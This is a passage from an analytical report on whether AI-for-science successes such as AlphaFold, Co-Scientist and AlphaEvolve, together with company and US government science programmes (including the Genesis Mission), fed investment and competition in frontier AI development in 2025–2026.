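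Comparing the companies provides no more evidence that AlphaFold drove investment. Meta's spending grew the most in 2025, by 84 per cent, although it had closed its protein team two years before. Google's grew by 74 per cent, Amazon's by 61 and Microsoft's by 56. Google did plan the largest increase of the four for 2026, to nearly double its 2025 spending. The prize could, in principle, have persuaded an executive to build more, and because buying and building take time, the spending would have risen about then. But by early 2026 Google had a successful Gemini 3 and a growing cloud business, which could also explain the increase.

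### Why the dates cannot prove cause

Eight yearly figures are too few to separate the effects of AlphaFold 2, ChatGPT, the Nobel Prize, interest rates, better models and rising revenue, several of which arrived together. The money also lags the decisions behind it, by weeks for a start-up's funding round and by a year or more for a data centre. Depending on the assumed lag, the 2024 bend could be a result of ChatGPT, GPT-4 or something earlier.

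OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion the week before the Nobel announcements in October 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers* (2024). If the investors had signed ten days later, the deal would have looked like a response to the prizes, so the timing of an investment can be misleading about its cause.

Revenue is the strongest rival explanation for investment in the later years. The AI Index estimates, from company statements and press reports, that by early 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year and Anthropic's at $19 billion. Investors could by then value these companies on their revenue, whatever they thought of protein research. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*, connects a rise of about 65 per cent in Alphabet's shares by the end of 2025, more than a year after the Nobel Prize was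 announced, with Gemini 3 and the popular image generator Nano Banana.

Capital spending is also an imperfect measure of the AI race. Amazon spent about $38 billion of its 2025 total outside its cloud division, mostly on its retail business. Google's data centres serve Search and YouTube as well as Gemini, and the company does not say how it divides them among these products. If anything, this makes a small effect from AlphaFold even harder to detect.

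### The funding rounds of science companies

Investors also put money directly into companies that use AI for science, and the table includes the best-known rounds. The figures for Xaira and for Isomorphic's 2026 round come from *Pharma Races to Scale AI as Billions Flow into Drug Discovery*, an article in the biotechnology magazine GEN. The figures for Warp come from *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (Stanciuc, 2026). Periodic and Lila announced their own rounds, and the New York Times reported the sum for Project Prometheus.

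| Company | What it does | Money raised | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xaira Therapeutics | Builds models of cells to find drugs | More than $1 billion at launch, 2024 | ARCH Venture Partners and Foresite |
| Isomorphic Labs | Designs drugs with successors to AlphaFold | $600 million, March 2025; $2.1 billion, May 2026 | Thrive Capital, both times |
| Periodic Labs | Uses AI and robots to look for new materials | $300 million, September 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz |
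| Lila Sciences | Runs automated laboratories for biology, chemistry and materials | $350 million, autumn 2025 | Braidwell and Collective Global |
| Project Prometheus | Develops AI for engineering and manufacturing | $6.2 billion by November 2025 | Jeff Bezos supplied part of it |
| Warp Sciences | Automates a step in drug chemistry | $215 million, October 2026 | Lightspeed Venture Partners |

Project Prometheus is by far the largest, but it is also the least clearly scientific, since it aims to help companies design and make products such as cars and spacecraft. Xaira, which Baker co-founded, had its billion dollars about six months before the Nobel Prize, so at least some of the investment was not a response to the prize.

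Warp wants to use robots in the United States to make variants of promising drug molecules that others have found. Researchers often make hundreds or thousands of variants to improve a molecule, and drug companies have long paid Chinese firms to do this because they are cheaper and faster. American drug companies worry about depending on China and sharing data with its firms, so part of Warp's appeal has little to do with AlphaFold.

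A scientific purpose can attract investors before a company has a product. Dina (2026), in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*, relays a TechCrunch report that Wang, an OpenAI researcher, was in talks to raise about $200 million at a $2 billion valuation for a company with no name or product. Wang disputed the figures without giving others, and Lightspeed, which was reportedly discussing leading the round, declined to comment.

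These are large sums for young companies, but frontier developers raise far more. OpenAI's funding round of March 2026 came to $122 billion. Dividing by Warp's round gives

$122,000 million ÷ $215 million ≈ 567

or about 570 times as much. OpenAI's single round was also about 11 times the whole table, or 27 times without Project Prometheus.

The ratio is extreme because Warp is a new company with about 20 employees. Warp raised nearly $11 million per employee, and OpenAI would need more than 11,000 employees to bring its round down to that amount per person. A researcher who leaves a frontier developer for a company like Warp will have far less computing power but may have plenty of money for her own experiments. Science companies can therefore compete for people more easily than one would expect from the totals.

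### Whether investors in frontier developers cite science

Frontier developers mention science when they raise money, usually as one goal among several. When OpenAI announced its $40 billion round in March 2025, it said the money would help it build systems for scientific discovery, personalised education and creativity on the way to AGI. It also mentioned computing and the 500 million people who used ChatGPT every week. Anthropic raised $13 billion that September and said it would use the money to meet demand from businesses, deepen its safety research and expand abroad.

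Science was more prominent in January 2025 at the launch of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. At the White House, Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, talked about using AI to detect cancer early and design a vaccine for each patient's tumour. OpenAI's written announcement emphasised American leadership, jobs and national security, which would probably have been enough to justify the plan without the medical uses.

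None of this shows that science was decisive, because stated reasons are weak evidence. Stronger evidence would be an investor who turned down a general-purpose developer until it produced a scientific result, or who paid more because of one. No such case is public. The AI Index counted 28 private AI investments above $1 billion in 2025, and investors in the largest could judge the companies by their revenue and number of users.

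AlphaFold seems to have helped raise money for drug discovery. GEN quotes Andrii Buvailo, an AI and biotechnology analyst, who thinks Thrive and Alphabet backed Isomorphic because they believe in its technology, its origins in AlphaFold and its partnerships with drug companies. He also considers a less flattering explanation, that valuations no longer depend on clinical results and investors are paying for "computational promise". Either way, AlphaFold's reputation brought money to Isomorphic, and that money reaches frontier AI development only if Isomorphic passes it on.

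Investors in science companies also worry about frontier developers. Simon Barnett of Dimension, an investment firm, told GEN that a science company needs to consider whether frontier developers will eventually absorb its technology, and needs something valuable that they cannot copy. Jory Bell of Playground Global thinks the advantage lies in data rather than models. If investors believe this, general-purpose models give science companies a reason to focus on laboratory work instead of building models that a frontier developer could replace.

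### Whether science companies' money reaches the race

A science company could contribute to the AI race without anyone intending it, by paying a frontier developer for models, renting computers from Google, Amazon or Microsoft, or buying chips from Nvidia, whose profits pay for the next generation of chips. Nvidia has invested in both Periodic and Lila, so some of its money may come back to it as chip sales.

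Warp's plans suggest that companies in its field buy little from frontier developers. Its team has bought robotic arms and AI chips, and its chemists will wear cameras and pressure-sensing gloves to collect data for its own models. Weil told Bloomberg that frontier models had not yet changed this kind of chemistry as they had changed software engineering and mathematics, because the models need experimental data. Companies whose work is mostly reading papers or writing code would probably buy more from frontier developers. Drug companies and start-ups rarely publish how much they spend on computing or where they spend it.

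Investment figures still put an upper limit on the flow. In 2025 investors put $27.2 billion into AI companies in medicine, pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, according to the AI Index. This total is generous because it includes companies that do no research. If the companies had spent all of it on cloud computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, it would have equalled 6.5 per cent of the $416 billion that the four large technology companies spent on buildings and equipment that year. If a third of the money went on computing and half of that reached those three providers, they would have received $4.5 billion, or about 1 per cent of the $416 billion, though these shares are guesses. For comparison, the four companies' planned spending for 2026 rose by about $75 billion between February and June.

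Part of that money would go to costs such as electricity, and only the profit could pay for new general-purpose models. So the direct payments are too small to have driven the race, and they would still be too small to drive it if they grew several times over.

The same investors often fund both AI-for-science companies and frontier developers. Thrive led both of Isomorphic's rounds and OpenAI's October 2024 round. Lightspeed led a round for Warp after leading a $3.5 billion round for Anthropic in March 2025. There is little sign that the science companies reduced funding for the frontier developers. A venture firm with a fixed amount to invest would have less for OpenAI if it backed Isomorphic, but Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied most of OpenAI's $122 billion. Nothing suggests that any of them would have invested more if Thrive had not backed Isomorphic.

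Money has also moved from a frontier developer to science investors. In 2026 Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a drug discovery start-up with about ten employees, for $400 million. GEN lists Dimension among the company's early backers. Investors who expect Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to buy promising science companies at such prices have another reason to fund them, even if the companies never bring a drug to market. Competition among frontier developers would then raise the value of science companies.

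## 2025 to 2026: the general-purpose laboratories open science programmes

While investors were funding science companies, the three main frontier developers began offering their general-purpose models to scientists. Google announced two systems built on Gemini, Co-Scientist in February 2025 and AlphaEvolve in May. OpenAI set up a group called OpenAI for Science in September, and Anthropic released Claude for Life Sciences in October.

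Co-Scientist and AlphaEvolve, unlike AlphaFold, consist mostly of instructions and software around Gemini, so both should improve whenever Google trains a better Gemini. Scientists who want better tools of this kind therefore have a reason to want a more capable general-purpose model, a reason AlphaFold's users never had. Kohli (2026) describes the change as a transition from AI systems that solve problems such as protein folding to ones that generate their own hypotheses.

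Narrow models are still in use, but a general-purpose model now decides when to run them and what to do with the results. Google is testing AlphaFold as a tool for Co-Scientist, and Anthropic's scientific software connects to Boltz-2 and OpenFold3, which predict the structures of biological molecules much as AlphaFold 3 does.

### Co-Scientist

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal, such as finding an existing drug that might work against a particular leukaemia. The system returns ranked hypotheses and a research proposal. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a group of agents, each of which runs on Gemini and has its own job:

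1. A supervisor agent splits the goal into tasks and runs many of them at the same time.
2. A generation agent draws on the scientific literature to propose hypotheses.
3. A proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, so that the system explores a range of ideas and does not waste effort on twenty versions of one.
4. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty, like a reviewer for a journal.
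5. A ranking agent compares hypotheses two at a time, partly by simulating a scientific debate between them.
6. An evolution agent combines and rewrites the best ones, which then compete again.
7. A meta-review agent collects what the debates turned up, uses it to adjust the system, and writes the final proposal.

The ranking uses Elo ratings, as chess does. The winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, and more if the loser had the higher rating. A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76 per cent of the time. Gemini both writes the hypotheses and judges the comparisons, so a high rating shows only that Gemini's reviews favour an idea, which may still be false. Google DeepMind tries to limit this problem by using most of the system's computing to check claims against papers and databases.

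Google's study appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, fifteen months after the company posted a first version. The figures here come from the first version and may differ from the published ones. Google checked the ratings on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4 per cent of the time. The ratings are therefore some guide to correctness, at least when the answer is already known. Seven experts also wrote 15 open research goals in their own fields and judged output on 11 of them. On average, they preferred Co-Scientist's output to that of ordinary language models, and gave it 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for likely impact. The sample was small, and nobody had yet tried the ideas.

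The laboratory tests are better evidence. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists three, all in biomedicine:

| Problem | What Co-Scientist proposed | What happened in the laboratory | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer | New uses for drugs, and combinations of drugs | Some showed promise against cancer cells grown in the laboratory | Drugs that work on cells in a dish often fail in patients |
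| Liver fibrosis, or scarring | Three groups of drug targets | Drugs aimed at two of the three reduced scarring in liver tissue grown from human cells | An outside researcher told New Scientist that the drugs were already known to work against scarring |
| Antimicrobial resistance | How certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria | The proposal matched a result that a team at Imperial College London had not yet published | The system had read an earlier paper by the team that contained part of the answer |

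The third case attracted the most attention, because Co-Scientist took two days to reach an answer that the Imperial team had spent about a decade on. The comparison exaggerates the time saved, since much of the decade went on experiments and Co-Scientist did none. José Penadés, who led the Imperial work with Tiago Costa, accepted that the pieces of the answer had already been published and thought the system's achievement was putting them together. Such a synthesis would still be useful to a laboratory deciding which of several ideas to test first.

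Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* classifies the system as semi-autonomous because a scientist stays involved throughout. According to Clinical Laboratory International, Co-Scientist's developers still want better links to automated laboratories and access to negative results. Scientists seldom publish negative results, so Co-Scientist can propose an experiment that somebody has already tried and abandoned.

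*Nature* published a paper on a similar system, Robin, on the same day. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, built Robin, which proposed a new treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. FutureHouse did not train a large model for the project, and Robin runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The project therefore depends on two companies competing at the AI frontier, although it does not compete there itself.

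### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as an imitation of natural selection. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that scores proposed solutions. Gemini writes altered versions of the starting program, the evaluator runs and scores them, and the best go back to Gemini for further changes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) explains that a small, fast version of Gemini produces many ideas while a larger one contributes fewer but better suggestions.

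AlphaEvolve is more reliable than Co-Scientist because its evaluator automatically discards programs that score badly, so Gemini can generate thousands of useless programs with little harm. But AlphaEvolve works only on problems where a computer can score the answer, which rules out most of biology unless someone has a good simulator.

DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. The mathematician Terence Tao, who has worked with the system, values it for quickly checking conjectures for counterexamples.

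People often confuse two of AlphaEvolve's results. One made Gemini's training slightly faster, and the other made Google's data centres in general slightly more efficient.

The training result involves a kernel, a small routine that a program runs repeatedly, which in this case multiplies large grids of numbers. AlphaEvolve found a better way to break the grids into pieces. This made the kernel 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by about 1 per cent. *Google’s AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math* notes that the 23 per cent is an average gain over methods that human experts had designed.

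The two percentages differ because the kernel is only one part of training. If *f* is its share of the training time, then

*f* × 0.23 ≈ 0.01, so *f* ≈ 0.04

The kernel took up about 4 per cent of training time, or about 5 per cent if the 23 per cent is an increase in speed rather than a reduction in running time. Eliminating its running time would therefore have shortened training by at most about 5 per cent.

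One per cent is small compared with the growth of the field. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train leading language models grows four to five times a year. If compute grows *g* times a year, a 1 per cent saving is worth

365 × ln(1/0.99) ÷ ln *g* days

of that growth, which comes to 2.6 days when *g* is 4 and 2.3 days when it is 5. Ten separate savings of the same size would be worth between three and four weeks. On a training run that cost $1 billion, 1 per cent would be $10 million, which is a good return on a research project but would not change who leads the race.

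Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve cuts work on kernels from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Without AlphaEvolve, engineers might therefore have found some of the 1 per cent saving themselves a little later. In that case, AlphaEvolve's contribution was partly to free those engineers for other work. That could matter more than the saving, but Google has not measured it.

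The data centre result concerns Borg, the system that assigns jobs to Google's machines. When a machine runs out of memory, its spare processing power cannot be used. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for fitting jobs together, which recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Google had been using the rule for more than a year when it announced the result in May 2025.

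The 0.7 per cent scheduling gain is probably larger in absolute terms than the 1 per cent kernel gain, because it applies to all of Google's computing, while the kernel gain applies only to training Gemini. The kernel gain would be larger only if training used more than 70 per cent of Google's capacity, and Google's computers also run Search, YouTube and other companies' software. Google has not reported how much of the recovered capacity went to Gemini, so the 0.7 per cent cannot be counted as faster training.

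A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing Google's next TPUs. The system had also taken two days to find a better rule for managing a cache, the fast memory that holds data a program will soon need, a task that had previously taken people months. Google sells access to AlphaEvolve through its cloud business, and the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The much larger gain at Klarna suggests that Google's own code had little room left for improvement. Klarna is not a frontier developer, but a frontier developer with less optimised software than Google's might gain more than 1 per cent.

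These are the clearest published measurements of a discovery tool speeding up a frontier developer's work, although all of them come from Google. AlphaEvolve is unusual among scientific projects because Google's computing bill is so large that the savings alone would have justified building it. Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement covered data centres, chips and training before mathematics. Other groups have since released open versions of the method, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, so rivals can use it too.

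### OpenAI for Science

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, announced OpenAI for Science in posts on 2 September 2025. Weil (2025) described its aim as "the next great scientific instrument", an AI platform to speed up discovery. He wanted a small team of world-class academics who were "completely AI-pilled" (thoroughly convinced of AI's importance) and great science communicators. They would work with OpenAI's researchers to prove that its models were ready to help with fundamental science.

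The demand for communicators suggests that reputation was part of the plan from the start. Weil offered four examples of what AI could already do. In one, GPT-5 Pro spent 17 minutes improving a mathematical bound from a paper by Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, who checked the proof himself. In another, an immunologist reported that GPT-5 had taken under five minutes to repeat most of an analysis that had taken his team more than a month. These anecdotes are impressive, but the people who chose them wanted to show what the models could do. A third example, the redesign of proteins used in stem cell research, came from a custom model that OpenAI had built for the purpose, so it is weak evidence of what GPT-5 could do.

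Weil added that there were many more examples, "not to mention things like AlphaFold from our friends at GDM", meaning Google DeepMind. He was citing a rival's narrow model to support a programme based on general-purpose models. This is the kind of borrowing one would expect if science feeds the race, but a half-sentence in a series of posts is only slight evidence that AlphaFold influenced OpenAI's decision.

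The group had mixed results in its first months. In October Weil withdrew a claim that GPT-5 had solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In January 2026 the group launched Prism, a web-based AI workspace for researchers. According to Mint (2026), GPT-5.2 had by then scored 92 per cent on GPQA, compared with 39 per cent for GPT-4.

By spring OpenAI was cutting projects that the press called "side quests". Fidji Simo, who ran its products, told staff in March that the company had to simplify what it offered. OpenAI closed Sora, its video application, which was losing about $1 million a day according to a TechCrunch report cited in Particle News' *OpenAI loses three senior leaders as it consolidates projects around Codex*. On 17 April Weil announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI for Science was "being decentralized into other research teams". OpenAI closed Prism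 after three months and moved its team of about ten to Codex, the company's coding application. Weil later founded a drug chemistry company, Warp Sciences.

Within days of closing its science group, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for life science researchers. *Researchers say Anthropic’s release of Claude Science will help speed up drug discovery* (Poltorak, 2026) describes the models' purpose as speeding up research and drug discovery.

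In July OpenAI began offering academics free access to its best models. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, it promised accounts for 100,000 researchers through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. Each approved researcher could invite up to four colleagues, who counted towards the 100,000, so the programme might reach as few as 20,000 research groups. OpenAI launched a science blog on 15 November. The next day it doubled the number of places to 200,000, according to its *Science* page, and published a study of how more than 1,800 scientists used ChatGPT.

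### Whether OpenAI dropped science or absorbed it

One reading of these events is that OpenAI considered science expendable. The company was preparing to go public, and Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast, largely from coding. When OpenAI needed to focus, it closed Prism, moved the ten people who had built it to a coding product that was one of its most competitive, and lost the executive who had started the group. On this reading, the closure is a small example of the AI race taking people away from science. Mint concluded that specialised applications do not last long at OpenAI unless they soon make money.

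The other reading is that OpenAI absorbed science into its main work. According to Particle News, OpenAI said it wanted scientific work closer to the teams building models, products and infrastructure. Companies often say something like this when they close a department, so OpenAI's later actions are better evidence. GPT-Rosalind, the free accounts and the blog all followed the closure, and the November posts credit GPT-6 Astra, its main model, with helping to turn a physicist's idea into a detailed proof.

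The two readings are about different things. OpenAI could do without a separate science group and application, but it kept science as a use for its general-purpose models and publicised it more than before. This suits a company in a race, because a group that chooses its own scientific problems competes with the main model for people and computers. Scientists who use the main model need mostly computing, and they may find faults that OpenAI wants to fix anyway. OpenAI now describes its strategy as leaving the choice of problems to researchers.

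Numbers that could settle how much OpenAI lost are not public. They would include how many of the academics Weil hired stayed, and how much compute OpenAI allowed for scientific projects before and after April. The size of the free programme offers only a partial answer. A year of access is worth roughly the $200 a month that OpenAI charges for a ChatGPT Pro account, as Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports, so the original 100,000 accounts would have cost

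100,000 × $200 × 12 = $240 million

at the list price. OpenAI's entire commitment to outside scientific research is "more than $250 million" through 2027, and this also includes a $50 million programme for research institutions and work for the US government's Genesis Mission. OpenAI is therefore probably counting the accounts at less than the list price, which is reasonable, because many of the academics would never have bought one. The $250 million is about 1 per cent of the $25 billion a year at which the AI Index estimated OpenAI's revenue in early 2026.

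### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic started later than Google and did not build a system like AlphaFold. Its AI for Science programme gives researchers credits to use Claude. In October 2025 it launched Claude for Life Sciences, which connects Claude to software that laboratories already use and helps with tasks from reading papers to drafting regulatory documents. According to CNBC's *Anthropic launches Claude Life Sciences to give researchers an AI efficiency boost* (2025), Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of biology and life sciences, wanted "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life science work to run on Claude, as was already the case with coding.

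In March 2026 Anthropic started a science blog, eight months before OpenAI did. In *Introducing our Science Blog* (2026), the company described faster scientific progress as a core part of its mission and admitted that models still invent results and flatter their users.

Claude Science followed on 30 June and is Anthropic's largest scientific product so far. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes an application in which one general agent takes a scientist's request, divides the work among specialised agents and draws on more than 60 scientific databases. The application can write analysis code, ask permission to run it on the laboratory's own computers, and draw the figures. It stores the code behind each figure so another scientist can check or repeat the work. A separate reviewer agent looks for wrong citations and for numbers that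 do not match the code.

Anthropic's examples come from scientists who tried the application early. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, used to spend up to two years writing a long review of his field with his team, and now has about ten reviews, many of them over 100 pages. Stephen Francis, who studies brain tumours at the University of California, San Francisco, reported that analyses took about a tenth of the time, and his group checked the results independently. Both accounts are testimonials on a product page, and the reviews are useful only if people read them. Still, these tasks are ordinary, time-consuming parts of research, and they are probably a better guide to how most scientists will use these models than a famous discovery would be.

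Anthropic spends little on its grants. It offered up to $30,000 in credits to each of up to 50 projects, or $1.5 million at most, but paid $400 million for the drug discovery start-up Coefficient Bio. Noqta's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also starting its own drug programme for neglected diseases, which mostly affect poor countries and offer drug companies little profit. If the programme goes ahead, Anthropic is likely to gain mainly reputation and experience from it.

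### What the companies expect to gain

The three companies describe similar benefits to science, but their public statements point to different benefits for themselves:

| Company | Revenue | Data and feedback | Recruits | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Sells AlphaEvolve through Google Cloud; has tested a business version of Co-Scientist with companies such as Daiichi Sankyo and Bayer Crop Science | Developed Co-Scientist with researchers from over 100 institutions | No public claim | *Nature* paper; work with well-known mathematicians |
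| OpenAI | Gives academics free access; offers GPT-Rosalind to life science researchers | Wants academics to report where its models fall short; does not train on their data by default | Weil sought a few leading academics | Wanted to prove that its models were ready for fundamental science |
| Anthropic | Sells Claude Science as part of its paid plans; wants a large share of life science work | Asks early users how to improve the product; laboratories' datasets stay on their own computers | Employs many researchers from biophysics, chemistry and neuroscience | Presents scientific progress as part of its mission |

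Revenue from science is probably small so far. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports nearly 8.4 million ChatGPT messages a week on advanced science and mathematics by the end of 2025, up about 47 per cent in a year. People were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so science and mathematics made up less than one message in 2,000. Scientists' questions may use far more computing than most, and their employers may pay more, but the count is not evidence that revenue from science is funding OpenAI's next model. OpenAI still gave the weekly figure as 8.4 million in July 2026, so either use had stopped growing or the company had reused an old number.

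Science could most plausibly become a large source of revenue the way coding did, as Anthropic suggests. Programmers' employers pay a great deal for AI, and drug companies have big research budgets and expensive staff. If life science work moved to Claude as programming did, the fees would help pay for the next Claude, and Google and OpenAI would have another market to compete in. None of the three companies has published its revenue from science, so outsiders cannot tell how far this has gone.

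Outlook Business' *OpenAI’s push into research labs explained* interprets free access as a way of embedding OpenAI's technology in scientific research. A doctoral student who learns to work with ChatGPT may want it in her next job, and her university may buy accounts when the free year ends. The programme offers less to people who study AI itself. Axios points out that they need a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, to test its behaviour independently, and OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to release them because they fear misuse.

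Recruitment matters less than it did for AlphaFold, which brought biologists and chemists to DeepMind. OpenAI's science group was small and lasted seven and a half months. Anthropic's scientists work partly on improving Claude's scientific ability. Because Claude is a general-purpose model, a chemist who joins Anthropic to do this contributes directly to the race, unlike one who joined the AlphaFold team.

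The effect of prestige has changed most. Prestige intensifies Tullock's contest only if a company has to win the race to get it, and AlphaFold won Google prestige that did not depend on having a good chatbot. OpenAI, by contrast, promoted its programme for academics partly with the results of GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model that writes code and answers customers' emails. The model scored 83 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research mathematics. A rival that wants to beat that score has to build a better general-purpose model, because improving a specialised system such as AlphaFold would not help.

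## 2025 to 2026: government science programmes and the language of national competition

On 24 November 2025, a month after Anthropic released Claude for Life Sciences, President Donald Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up scientific research with AI. He put it under the Department of Energy, which owns 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Britain, the European Union and China already had programmes of their own.

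A government can do more for frontier developers than any single investor, because it can offer data, land, electricity and lighter regulation as well as money. If scientific successes intensify competition at the frontier by influencing officials, the effect is most likely to be visible in the Genesis Mission.

### What Trump ordered

Trump opened his order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), by writing that America was in a "race for global technology dominance" in AI. He called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which built the first atomic bombs. The comparison is partly historical, since the Energy Department and several of its laboratories grew out of that project.

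The word "race" appears only in the order's opening paragraph, and Trump named no rival country. Most of the order is about research. It requires the Secretary of Energy to set up the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to join supercomputers, federal data, AI models and robotic laboratories into one system. For example, a laboratory with decades of measurements on alloys could train a model on them, have the model suggest a new alloy, have robots make and test it, and add the result to the data for the next attempt. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) calls this "closed-loop".

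The models in the order are mostly "domain-specific foundation models", meaning large models that each cover one scientific field. They would be broader than AlphaFold 2 but much narrower than Gemini. Trump also asked for computers that can support "large-scale model training", and for faster development and use of AI. So the department could train a general-purpose model under the order, but it does not have to.

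The laboratories employ roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technicians, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). The department has organised them into teams for data, computing, models, national challenges and partnerships with companies. Trump gave the Secretary a series of deadlines:

| Deadline | Task | What happened |
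|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 national challenges | The department announced 26 in February, and the list had grown to 33 by July |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models and plan how to add more | Laboratories have prepared hundreds of datasets, with much work left |
| 22 July 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments | The department had already funded 14 robotics and automation projects in December 2025 |
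| 21 August 2026 | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | Officials showed it in a video on 22 July |
| 24 November 2026 | Report to the President on progress, then every year | The first report fell due on the order's anniversary |

The Genesis Mission order contains no budget. It makes its provisions subject to available appropriations seven times, so the work depends on money Congress has approved. Carl Coe, the Department of Energy's chief of staff, nevertheless described the mission as "on par with" the Manhattan Project, according to MeriTalk's *DOE to Unveil First Genesis Mission Awards July 22* (2026). The Manhattan Project had one product and cost about $2 billion at the time, or more than $30 billion in today's money.

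### What the first year delivered

The department announced its first awards on 10 December 2025. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) puts the total at "over $320 million". Some of this money would probably have gone to similar work anyway. Part of it came from the $150 million that Congress had set aside for scientific data and AI models for science in a tax law passed that July. According to a breakdown by Strategic Partnerships, about $126 million went to Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing, a programme the department has run since 2001.

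In March the department invited teams from laboratories, universities and companies to apply for another $293 million. It received about 5,000 proposals, compared with a few hundred for a typical large call. In July it chose 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4 (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. Most of the others are nine-month projects worth $500,000 to $750,000. In October the department added 12 larger projects, bringing the total, with some small ones, to 297.

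| Money | Amount | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First awards, December 2025 | Over $320 million | Awarded, mostly to national laboratories |
| Team projects, July 2026 | About $250 million | Selected, with final terms to be negotiated |
| Larger projects, October 2026 | $159 million | Selected |
| White House request for the department's AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | Rejected by both chambers of Congress |
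| Senate draft for Genesis work in three offices, fiscal 2027 | Up to about $467.8 million | Not yet law |
| Commitments by all federal agencies | Over $5 billion | A mixture of awards, future calls, data and facilities |
| Commitments by companies and other partners | About $2.5 billion | Mostly computing, model access and credits |

The $5 billion figure that officials often quote for the Genesis Mission is the least certain. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes federal commitments from more than 15 agencies without breaking them down. The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The 2027 amount was a plan, because Congress had not yet passed that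 year's budget.

The platform exists at least in an early form. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a demonstration at a conference in Washington that, after delays and false starts, turned out to be a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience. The video showed researchers signing in once, choosing an AI model and starting work without a separate purchase.

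The department had committed to many of the machines before the order. In October 2025, a month earlier, it announced two supercomputers with AMD at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, Lux and Discovery, and two with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Discovery is due in 2028. In *The Genesis Mission*, Jamison (2026) counts both Oak Ridge machines among the laboratory's contributions to the programme.

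There are few scientific results to report yet, as the nine-month projects awarded in July will run into spring 2027. In an interview for FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and director of the mission, cited the platform, the prepared datasets and a group of partners that had grown to about 70 as evidence of progress. He also said that a shortage of money was keeping the mission from having the impact it should.

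The main goal will also be hard to check. Gil wants to double, within a decade, the productivity and impact of the roughly $1 trillion America spends on research and development each year. Coe has promised the same in five years. Research has no agreed unit of output, and at a conference in November Gil and two laboratory directors would not name a single result by which to judge the mission, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026).

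### What frontier developers give and get

Companies have so far put more into the mission than the Department of Energy has awarded to everyone else. In December 2025, 24 organisations signed memorandums of understanding, which are statements of intent, not contracts. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and two of the science companies, Periodic Labs and Project Prometheus, but not Meta.

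By October 2026, 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google promised $150 million each (CoinGape, 2026, *Anthropic Backs U.S. Genesis Mission With $150 Million to Expand Claude AI*). The two chipmakers account for more than 60 per cent of the total, and the three frontier developers for about 21 per cent.

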